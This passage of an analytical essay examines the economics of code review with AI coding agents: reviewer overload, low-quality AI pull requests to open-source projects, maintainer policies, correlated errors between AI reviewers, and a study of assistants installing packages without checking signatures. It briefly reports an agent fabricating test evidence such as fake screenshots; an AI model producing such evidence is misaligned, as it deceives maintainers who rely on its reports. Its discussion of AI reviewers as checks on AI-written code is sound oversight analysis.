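Meta similarly caps the changes from its automated sources, with limits ranging from 10 to 2,000 a day for each set of preset agent instructions, to stop any one set from flooding the system. Adams and colleagues don't report what effect the caps had on their own. Caps are also easier to enforce on machines than on colleagues working to a deadline.

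Adding review capacity without limiting how much code is submitted may help less than a manager would hope, because easier review can attract more code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines GitHub projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, although the pull requests were smaller. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster, yet people who used it were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up. The tools didn't necessarily cause the trouble, since overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI.

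Newman and colleagues also asked which measures had helped. Respondents marked the measures they had used or seen, then picked the two most helpful. I added the last column, which divides the second figure by the first to avoid penalising measures that few people had tried.

| Measure | Used or seen | In top two | Top two among users (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell reviewers what the author intended | 36% | 26% | 72% |
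| Expect authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Block changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Have the employer reward or encourage review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

These opinions come from one company, where about 9% of those invited responded, and the survey didn't examine whether any of the measures reduced errors or delays. Still, the pattern makes sense. Most of the measures near the top ask the code's author to do something before the reviewer starts, and the ten-minute description ranks highest. Extra hours rank last, even though most respondents review code and might have been expected to want them.

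### Counting review as work

The typical respondent in that survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. Houck cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on it, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week. People doing two or three times as much of a task as they would like will be tempted to rush, especially if the work goes unrewarded. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained that time spent reviewing was "not factored into anything". Another described an expectation to merge three pull requests a week.

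An employer could include review in performance evaluations, as Newman and colleagues recommend, but deciding what to count is difficult. If the company with the doubling target had rewarded the number of reviews, its reviewers would have earned more by approving twice as many pull requests without comment. Rewarding the number of comments would have produced more comments, possibly written by an AI. An employer could set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside its output target, as He and colleagues suggest. Depth is harder to fake than a count, but somebody has to judge it, for example by reading a small sample of reviews each month.

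A quota is simpler. If each developer at the ticket company had to do an hour of review for every change she submitted, the 60 weekly changes would bring 60 hours of review instead of the current 20. The quota would also discourage the ten developers from submitting their $80 changes, since each submission would require an hour of reviewing.

However, an hour from someone who has never seen the payment code is less useful than an hour from the reviewer who knows how the database stores times. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a few people did a very large number of reviews. A quota would relieve them, but if they knew the code best, it would also replace some of their reviews with worse ones. The ticket company could let its experts meet their quota by explaining the code to newer reviewers. This would take some review time now, but more people would be able to check refund code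 later.

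## What open-source maintainers may ask of people who submit AI-written code

Suppose the ticket company converts show times with an open-source library that one volunteer maintains in her spare time, about four hours a week. A stranger looking for a programming job tells a coding agent to improve something in the library and submits the result without reading it.

He has a 2% chance of getting the change merged, which would be worth $300 to him because he could show it to employers. His expected gain is $6 and the few minutes he spends cost him $5, so he submits it. The maintainer needs 15 minutes to see that the change is useless, which is $25 of her time at the ticket company's rates. Even if a good change would be worth $200 to the library, or $4 per submission on average, the two of them together lose an average of $20. He wouldn't have written the change by hand, because that would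 have taken him an afternoon.

A maintainer and a stranger who submits AI-written code have no common employer who could make him prepare his changes properly, so the maintainer bears the work of reviewing them, and only she has a reason to reduce it. She is entitled to ask for almost anything, because she gives her work away and never promised to review his. Deciding what is worth asking for is harder, because every demand also burdens newcomers who would have helped the project.

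### Is reviewers' attention a commons?

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that careless AI contributions create a tragedy of the commons. "AI slop" usually means low-quality content that people produce in bulk with AI. In Garrett Hardin's classic example of the tragedy, herders share a pasture. Each herder gains from adding another animal, but everyone shares the harm from overgrazing, so they keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. For Baltes and colleagues, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise.

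The comparison works only if maintainers' attention gets used up, nobody can keep outsiders away, and contributors gain from changes that took them little effort.

Better AI won't by itself solve the problem of maintainers' limited attention, because good contributions use it up as well as bad ones. Baltes and colleagues report that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared. Accurate AI-assisted reports were still arriving in large numbers, and were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs.

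Unlike an overgrazed pasture, though, the maintainer's time is replenished, and she has another four hours next week. The lasting damage comes when she stops maintaining the project. According to a message on a mailing list for open-source mentors, cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), several groups within the Python project were taking a year off because of burnout.

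It is less clear how much attention each bad change takes. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. Half of the rejected ones closed within about six hours, and the typical one had a single comment. If our maintainer could reject the stranger's change in two minutes, it would cost her about $3, and the two of them would roughly break even.

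Hardin's pasture was open to all, but the maintainers of a GitHub project decide what to merge, and can close pull requests and block people. Since June 2026, GitHub has also let them limit the number of open pull requests from users who don't have permission to change the code directly. But maintainers often can't tell whom to keep out without using the attention they are trying to save.

Ignoring submissions is especially risky for security reports, because a maintainer who ignored them all would eventually miss a real vulnerability. Afroz and colleagues note that the share of valid reports at curl had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Rather than ignore them all, curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026, which removed one reason to send bad ones.

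Contributors' gains are the hardest part to establish. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data, partly because people rarely label a change as slop and then merge it. Few of these contributors got anything into a project, though they may have gained just from submitting something. In Baltes, Cheong and Treude's earlier study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), developers on Reddit and Hacker News blamed bug bounties, a bad job market and GitHub's public graphs of each user's activity. These developers were guessing at other people's motives, and most of them probably already had a complaint, because the study covers 1,154 posts from discussions that contain the phrase "AI slop".

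The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had one. They don't seem to come mainly from a few people submitting in bulk, although one author submitted 52. Many of the others may have been beginners who thought they were helping. Their pull requests take maintainers just as long to review, but their good intentions are a reason to decline politely.

There is good evidence for an externality, but a tragedy of the commons isn't inevitable, because maintainers decide which changes to accept. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that communities can avoid it, drawing on Elinor Ostrom, who documented groups that looked after shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. They suggest that contributors and reviewers agree on the evidence each change needs, and that sanctions start with returning an incomplete change and become stricter for repeat offenders.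 This suits people who keep contributing, but someone who submits one change and leaves takes no part in making the rules and never faces the stricter sanctions, so maintainers also need rules that work on a first submission.

### Correct changes that are hard to review

Suppose the library gives the wrong hour for one region. A contributor's agent rewrites 1,500 lines, and every result is now right. The contributor writes in the description only that the change "improves reliability", adds no tests, and can't explain why the agent replaced the table of past clock changes. The maintainer might need her whole week to find out that the change is correct.

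Another contributor edits 12 lines. She names the region, explains what was wrong, adds a test, and mentions that she hasn't checked dates before 1970. The maintainer tries a date in 1965 and gets the wrong hour. The change is incorrect, but the maintainer reviewed it in five minutes and can tell her exactly what to fix.

The second change is wrong but much easier to review. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on the reviewer when a change arrives without an explanation, evidence or a responsible person. A maintainer can reasonably expect a newcomer to say what the change is for and what remains unchecked, though not to be right every time. Providing this information takes honesty and a few minutes, but no expertise in time zones.

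### What reviewers say they want

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 26% and a minor one for another 35%.

The researchers asked whether respondents would accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests passed. These are the shares who said they were likely or very likely to do so:

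| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. For any behaviour the tests don't cover, the reviewer has to rely on the author's judgement of whether it has changed, and an author who left the work to an agent may not have made that judgement. The real gaps are probably smaller than those in the table, because respondents always got the question about human-authored changes first, and the question about AI-authored ones put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation.

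Respondents were fairly generous to newcomers they suspected of submitting AI output and then disappearing. Only 13% would close a change because it looked like unedited AI output. The most common responses were to ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before review (56%) or to discuss the problem before submitting anything (38%). Reviewers also said they cared more about how a newcomer behaved than about reputation. A professional response to the first comments was highly influential for 82%, and evidence of testing for 81%, but an active GitHub profile for only 23%. This helps honest beginners, who can answer questions well before they have built up a history.

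Many respondents also said they would explain and teach when the contributor had clearly worked on a change, but would otherwise only check whether it was safe to merge. One thought it unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". A beginner who hides behind polished AI text may therefore miss the teaching that would have been the best reason to contribute.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how reviewers check AI-authored changes differently from human-authored ones. It also covers 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so it almost certainly uses the same survey and is not independent confirmation. About 65% initially trusted AI-authored changes less. The share who considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient evidence rose from 29% for human-authored changes to 55% for AI-authored ones, and they relied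 less on test coverage for the AI-authored ones. If they still had doubts at the end, 44% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. Twice as many would pause an AI-authored change as a human-authored one because it was unclear who owned it.

These extra checks are self-reported. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labelled as human- or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept mistakes. In a smaller experiment with 28 participants, people who knew an AI had written the code did check it differently. I therefore consider the survey good evidence of what reviewers want from contributors, but weaker evidence that they catch more errors in AI-written code.

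### What happened to one-time contributors

Afroz and colleagues looked for effects in the records of 294 widely used projects. They used a statistical model to project weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 into 2025, then compared the projection with what happened. The number of pull requests was 6.8% higher than projected. Among one-time contributors (people who had submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project), the share of pull requests merged was 18.18% lower than projected.

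In absolute terms, the merge rate fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly 50% to 41%. That is still a large fall, but it affects few pull requests. The published estimates imply that one-time contributors submitted only about one pull request in twenty. They account for about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and people who had contributed more than once submitted nearly all the rest. The extra submissions and the lower merge rate produced about 50 more unmerged pull requests a week from one-time contributors, an average of one every six weeks for each of the 294 projects.

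These figures don't suggest that strangers flooded the typical popular project with pull requests in 2025, though an average can hide a project that receives dozens. Some of the growth came from projects with paid staff, such as Elastic's Kibana, which went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

Afroz and colleagues also couldn't see who used AI. They attribute the changes to AI because developers' complaints converged in 2025, but they can't separate its effects from those of anything else that changed that year. For example, maintainers may have become stricter with strangers and rejected changes they would once have helped to improve. That could itself be a reaction to AI, but it would harm honest newcomers and wouldn't mean their work had got worse.

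The problem has probably grown since. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers flagged 62 pull requests as slop in January 2026, 342 in May, and about as many in July. Part of the rise may be due to the label becoming popular. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and two of them had 42% of the total. Most projects may reject bad changes without labelling them.

### The rules that projects have adopted

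*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies for contributors in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allow AI help, 51% require contributors to disclose it, and 74% require human involvement, usually from someone who has reviewed and understood the code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) later examined 281 policies from a larger group of projects and found that 83% allowed AI help with code and 49% required disclosure. In both studies, the researchers found a policy in only about one in eight popular repositories.

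The rules are also very new. In 2026, projects created 84 of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, and they have already revised about half of the 92.

Projects' rules vary widely. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to name the AI tool they used, say how much it did, and be able to explain the code without its help. The photo-management project immich asks people not to submit AI-generated pull requests, because the back-and-forth these need is a poor use of its developers' time. ClickHouse, a database, doesn't require disclosure, since it considers AI as ordinary a tool as a keyboard. According to Afroz and colleagues, the Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code but requires a person to sign off on it and take legal responsibility, and uses an "Assisted-by" tag to mark it. The kernel project has also moved duplicate AI-generated security reports off its private list.

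Projects are harsher in enforcing their rules than the reviewers in the survey. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures in the policies, of which 48% involved closing pull requests aggressively and 21% involved banning or blocking users. People may describe themselves as kinder than they are. It is also easier to be patient with one hypothetical newcomer than after dealing with dozens of real ones in a month.

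### Who bears the cost of each rule

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt various measures. The last column in this table is a judgement based on how each measure works, not a survey result.

| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and scans | 73% | Everyone who submits |
| Closing changes with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% | Newcomers whose good changes look suspicious |
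| Having contributors show that they understand the change | 67% | Contributors, and maintainers who judge the answers |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | Contributors who tell the truth |
| Using an AI reviewer as a first filter | 48% | Maintainers who set it up and check its comments |
| Requiring a verified identity or an endorsement | 39% | Newcomers without contacts |
| Getting more people to sort submissions | 34% | Volunteers |

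The two most popular measures need little extra work from maintainers. The least popular one is understandably so, because it needs more volunteers and there are already too few.

A ban on AI-written code is easy to announce but hard to enforce. People who obey it write the code by hand or don't contribute, while a careless submitter can deny using AI, and the maintainer then has to guess. Raskin and colleagues found 117 flagged pull requests for which maintainers gave no reason beyond the change looking AI-generated. Some of those contributors may just have been inexperienced. About 4% of all flagged contributors protested, some saying they hadn't used AI, but a wrongly accused beginner might leave quietly. A ban can still make sense for a project with so little review time that it would rather lose some good changes than sort through the bad ones.

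Maintainers may ask contributors to disclose that AI helped write a change. Disclosure takes only one sentence, but reviewers say it makes them trust the change less. Someone who lies avoids that distrust, and a maintainer usually can't prove the lie. Only 14% of people whose pull requests were flagged had disclosed AI use when they submitted them. People who disclosed it and submitted good work would rarely end up in this sample, so the figure doesn't show how honest AI users are overall.

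Disclosure of AI use is more useful if it doesn't count against the contributor. Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, promises in its policy that it won't. Baltes and colleagues go further and would require the same evidence for every change, whatever its declared origin. Their proposed form asks which AI tools the contributor used, which parts they checked by hand, and how they checked them. A reviewer can act on the answers about checking even if the answer about tools is false.

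**Proof of testing.** Maintainers may ask contributors for evidence that they tested their code. The usual economic remedy for an externality is to charge for it, and a project could require a $10 deposit with each change, but that would be hardest on contributors with little money. Providing evidence requires effort instead of money, and the evidence is useful to the maintainer.

Suppose an honest newcomer spends $60 worth of time on a change with a 40% chance of being merged, and a merge is worth $300 to her too. She gains $60 on average, or $50 if she must spend another $10 to provide evidence that the change works. The careless stranger was only $1 ahead before this requirement, so he gives up.

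However, the stranger's agent might fabricate the evidence for 50 cents. He would then still submit, and only the honest newcomer would pay the full $10. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who received fabricated evidence, AI-generated "screenshots" of an interface that didn't exist.

The evidence therefore has to be hard to fake and quick to check. Baltes and colleagues suggest that a server run the contributor's test on the code from before the fix. The test should fail there, because the bug is still present, and pass on the new code. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, and takes almost none of the maintainer's time. But it wouldn't catch the mistake if a contributor had the wrong date for a clock change, because her test would fail on the correct old code and pass on her incorrect new code. The maintainer still has to ask where the date came from.

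An explanation can reveal that kind of error, but someone has to spend time listening to it. If the maintainer discussed every change for 15 minutes, 16 changes would fill her week. Baltes and colleagues would normally reserve these conversations for first-time contributors and people whose earlier changes had problems. This is sensible, though it puts the burden on newcomers. Some projects also insist that a person write the description, which is harder for someone who isn't fluent in English and uses AI to translate. A maintainer can make the rule fairer by saying that three plain sentences are fine, even with mistakes.

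A maintainer could keep a **trusted-contributor list** and look only at changes from people she knows or whom someone she knows has endorsed. This saves her the most time, and a stranger can't get around it by generating better text. But it shuts out honest newcomers who can't find a sponsor, however good their changes are.

If a project turned away all casual contributors, its maintainers might not notice the loss for years. In a study of popular GitHub projects that predates coding agents, Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but made under 2% of the commits. The project would lose very little code at first, but it would also lose people who might have become its next maintainers. Afroz and colleagues call this a rigidity trap, in which turning contributors away protects reviewers now but leaves the project with fewer reviewers later.

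A milder version lets strangers submit only one change at a time until the maintainer has merged something of theirs. Honest newcomers would have to wait between submissions, and the limit would stop a person who sends ten changes to the same project. But the median author in the slop study had only one flagged pull request, so the limit wouldn't have stopped most of them.

For a small project, it may be better to have newcomers describe the problem and get the maintainer's approval before writing any code. If she says no, the newcomer has lost five minutes instead of an afternoon, and she has read a paragraph instead of a diff. She still has to reply, though, and an agent can also write a plausible paragraph. In the slop study, two-thirds of the flagged pull requests already linked to an issue, so a link alone isn't enough. The maintainer needs to have agreed that she wants the change and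 that this person should make it.

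## When a second AI counts as an independent check

Many employers and maintainers who are short of reviewers have added an AI reviewer. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by its Copilot reviewer. Often an agent reviews its own code, as 47% of respondents reported in the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes. In the same survey, 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it gains if firms worry about either problem.

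"The same agent" could mean the agent rereading its own work or a new copy of it that has never seen the code. The value of either check depends on whether it finds errors that the agent missed the first time.

### What two checkers miss together

Two checkers are independent if the chance that one misses an error is the same whether or not the other misses it. Even programs from different companies may not be independent.

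Suppose each checker misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, they are independent. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same errors. Then

joint miss rate = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is what two independent checkers would both miss. The second is the extra overlap. This is the result for changes like the refund code, which have a 20% chance of a $2,000 error, when each checker misses 30% of errors:

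| Correlation | Errors that both miss | What the second check saves per change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | $84 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | $42 |
| 1 | 30% | $0 |

A second reviewer who catches 70% of errors when working alone may catch many of the errors the first reviewer missed, or none of them. Even unrelated reviewers usually miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. The correlation between their misses can also be negative, if each reviewer tends to catch the errors the other misses.

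The agent that wrote the refund code also checked it. It fixed the errors it noticed before the reviewer saw the code, so only the errors it missed remain. A reviewer with the same weaknesses will catch a smaller share of those than its general record suggests.

### Rereading, a fresh copy, another model or a tool

The ticket company could get a second opinion on the refund code in four ways.

If the agent reread its code in the same session, it would still have its earlier reasoning in context, including the mistaken assumption that the two times were in the same time zone. A fresh copy of the model would start without that conversation, but it would have the same training and would probably handle dates the same way. A model from another provider would have different training, but it would probably have learned from much of the same public code, and it would read the same description of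 the change.

The company could also use a tool that runs the code. A program that requests refunds for shows in a dozen cities records what the software does, not what a model predicts it will do. A proof tool can establish that a stated rule holds for every possible input. In both cases, someone other than the agent that wrote the code should still define the correct result.

A model from another provider doesn't help when the problem is missing information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers examined five short functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how obscure the business rule was. On a function that interpolated rates, all five reviews raised a different concern and declared the code correct. A panel of four models from three families produced the same range. The sample is tiny,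 but the result is unsurprising because a model can't check code against a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

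In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outnumbered. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three providers had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure is based on how far forecasts were off, so it can't be used directly in the formula above, and one of the models was GPT-4o, which is now old.

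The most direct test for code repeats a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program. Those programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to coding agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screening, and the researchers then ran them all on a million random inputs.

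At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents that Ron and colleagues could compare, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents had made the same mistake. They needed the smallest circle enclosing three points but computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

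Having three programs vote on each answer still cut average failures from 387 per million to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting protects well against one bad author but can't correct a mistake that most of the authors share.

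Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct solution from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. So mixing models helps, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

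These studies are about writing code. A model that would make a certain mistake when writing code will probably tend to miss it when reviewing code too, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Experiments with a second AI reviewer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts). Claude then reviewed the items, both in the original session and in fresh ones. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them.

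Starting a fresh session made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, Claude scored 27.1 in the original session and 28.6 in a fresh one, a gap that could easily be chance. It scored 21.7 on a second pass in the original session.

Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85. The mixed pair's advantage may not come from using another provider's model, because GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 145 errors that allow a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. Song acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from that of a better one.

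The mixed pair's misses also overlapped. Both reviewers missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.31, using a formula adjusted for their unequal miss rates. A program decided which findings matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It may have undercounted Claude's finds, because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

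*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and submitted a final version. Hidden tests determined which versions were correct.

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken | Correct before and after |
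|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 | 83 → 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 | 83 → 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 | 106 → 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 | 106 → 96 |

A second Codex session fixed almost two-thirds of Codex's wrong solutions, and Claude fixed slightly more. A review by the same model can therefore be worthwhile, though some of Codex's fixes were probably luck, since a rewrite is also a second attempt at the problem. But Codex fixed no more of Claude's errors than Claude did, and it broke 13 solutions that had been right. Claude made only ten errors, too few to settle whether another provider's model is better at spotting its mistakes. The 13 broken solutions do show that a weaker reviewer that can rewrite code can do harm. An AI reviewer that only comments is safer, because the developer can ignore bad advice.

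People also worry that a model will favour its own work. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated the less accurate ones, often especially those from its own provider. Shared errors can explain much of this without favouritism, because the grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked five models to pick out their own code, and they mostly couldn't. In an earlier version of the experiment, most models had scored 86% to 99%, because the prompt listed the models' names in the same order as their solutions. Claude Haiku seemed to prefer its own solutions, but the preference disappeared under tighter controls. For code review, shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem than self-recognition.

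### How many real defects automated review finds

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested eight review agents on 584 pull requests, each containing a known defect, and gave the agents access to the full codebase. The best agent found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments on 184 pull requests into tests, then measured whether an AI reviewer's comments helped a coding agent pass them. Claude Code made about seven comments per pull request, which led the coding agent to pass roughly a third of the tests.

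Anthropic's estimate for its own past incidents was also about a third. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement may be a coincidence, but together they make it hard to believe that current AI reviewers find most serious errors. A second reviewer would catch only some of the errors the first one missed. If each reviewer misses two-thirds of errors, both will miss about 45% of them if their misses are independent, and about 52% at the correlation in Song's experiment.

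False alarms are also a problem. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a new review tool of that name with Claude Code. Its creators ran the comparison, so their tool's advantage deserves some caution.

| Reviewer | Known defects found | Comments that matched a known defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| OpenCodeReview | 12–20% | 25–38% |

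When 7% or 8% of comments identify known defects, a developer reads about 13 comments for each such defect. If each comment takes five minutes to assess, that is about $110 of her time per defect. At 25% to 38%, the figure is between $20 and $35, but she learns about fewer defects. Which is better depends on how much a missed defect would cost.

These figures make the tools look worse than they are, because the benchmark counts a comment about a real defect as a false alarm if the defect isn't on its list. Developers who use such tools judge them more favorably. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to CodeRabbit's reviews and classed 35.8% of the issues as false positives. It also found that 43.3% of the comments concerned functional defects, which human reviewers seldom mention. That is an advantage if human reviewers comment mostly on style and design.

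A company can't necessarily reduce the number of errors an AI reviewer misses by telling it to look harder. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

### How people review code after an AI has

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers. They reviewed some code without help, some with a review by ChatGPT Plus, and some with a review that the researchers had written to cover every major issue and then disguised as ChatGPT's work.

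The developers adopted 89% of the issues the AI had raised. They concentrated on the lines it had pointed to and may have overlooked others. They saved no time, because they had to check its comments. The AI's review also did little to help them find the most serious problems. The models are two years out of date, and better comments might save time now. But developers could still concentrate on the lines a better model pointed to, since they would have even more reason to trust it.

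If the reviewer looks mainly where the AI has commented, she will tend to miss whatever the AI missed, even if she would have caught it when working alone. Showing her the AI's review therefore makes her check less independent and raises *r* in the formula. One way to avoid this is to have her read risky changes before opening the AI's comments.

In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked longer at code they believed an AI had written, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough review. People had written all the code, so the label alone caused the extra time. The study didn't show anyone an AI review. There is little other evidence, as Rahman and colleagues were still calling in October 2026 for controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily.

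Common practice may make the problem worse. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the tool missed. If the tool doesn't flag the line that compares two times, a person who looks only at the flags won't find the time-zone error either.

### A check that coding assistants rarely made

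Some checks require no judgement, and a tool can do them without sharing any of a model's blind spots. For example, a cryptographic signature lets anyone with a project's published key confirm that a software package came from that project. This is useful because attackers sometimes take over a maintainer's account or publish malicious packages under plausible names.

In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether AI assistants use such evidence. Shan made nine versions of each of six research-software projects. Some had a valid signature, a signed record of how the software was built, a list of its components, or a statement of the project's official channels. Others had a signature or build record from the wrong source, as a hijacked release might. Shan then gave six models copies with instructions to install them.

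In 2,114 trials, the assistants opened any of these files only 16 times, and in six of those cases they had already run the installation. They never ran a command to verify anything, so none of them could have noticed a wrong signature.

An approval step didn't help. Assistants that had to ask permission before each command opened a file in time in 3 of 960 trials, compared with 6 of 960 for those that didn't have to ask. But a script granted every request, so this doesn't show what would happen if a careful person decided.

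Shan also divided each model's total cost by the number of trials in which it opened a file before the decision to install. This came to $4.11 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $3.45 for Kimi K2.6, though the Kimi figure depends on a single trial. The most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, cost $50 over 50 trials and opened no files. These amounts reflect how rarely the assistants opened a file, since checking a signature takes very little computation.

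The assistants had some excuse for not checking, because the user had supplied the copy, which seems safer than a package from the internet, and had asked them only to install it. The containers had no internet access, so most installations failed. The study used six projects and one prompt for each setup, so the results may not apply to everyday development, and they don't show how assistants behave when told to check. Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant should verify every installation automatically. That seems right, because a rule that blocks unsigned packages works whether or not the model checks them.

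### What an automated review costs

In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, an added review cost 12 to 25 cents and took 30 to 75 seconds. The ticket company's reviewer costs the company that much for four to nine seconds of work. The contest problems needed only small single-file programs, so reviewing a change to a large codebase would cost more. Even so, the computing would usually cost far less than an hour of a person's time.

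Reading the comments costs more than the AI's review. If a developer spends a minute on each of the seven comments Claude Code typically made, the reading costs about $12, roughly 50 times as much. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an older study at a company, reports that its tool cost 48 cents per pull request. Pull requests took longer to close after the company introduced the tool, possibly because developers were fixing the problems it found. The company also still needed human reviewers.

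### Is AI review good enough for most changes?

People who think a second AI can serve as a check usually compare it with what would happen without one. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who argues that a team with more pull requests than its reviewers can study must either add an automated first pass or accept that human review "becomes performative". Osmani uses AI tools to sort pull requests on his projects, and thinks the depth of a review should depend on what would happen if the change were wrong. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who sends out risky changes without asking for a review needs human review until their record improves.

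The critics mainly worry that people will treat a passed review as proof. Catalini and colleagues write that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence".

The ticket company's numbers show how both sides can be right. Suppose the AI reviewer catches a third of the errors in changes like the refund code, and its review costs $12, including the time to read its comments. An hour of human review costs $100 and catches 60% of the remaining errors.

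| Who reviews | Cost of checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| AI only | $12 | $267 | $279 |
| Person only | $100 | $160 | $260 |
| AI, then a careful person | $112 | $107 | $219 |
| AI, then a person who catches only 30% of the rest | $112 | $187 | $299 |

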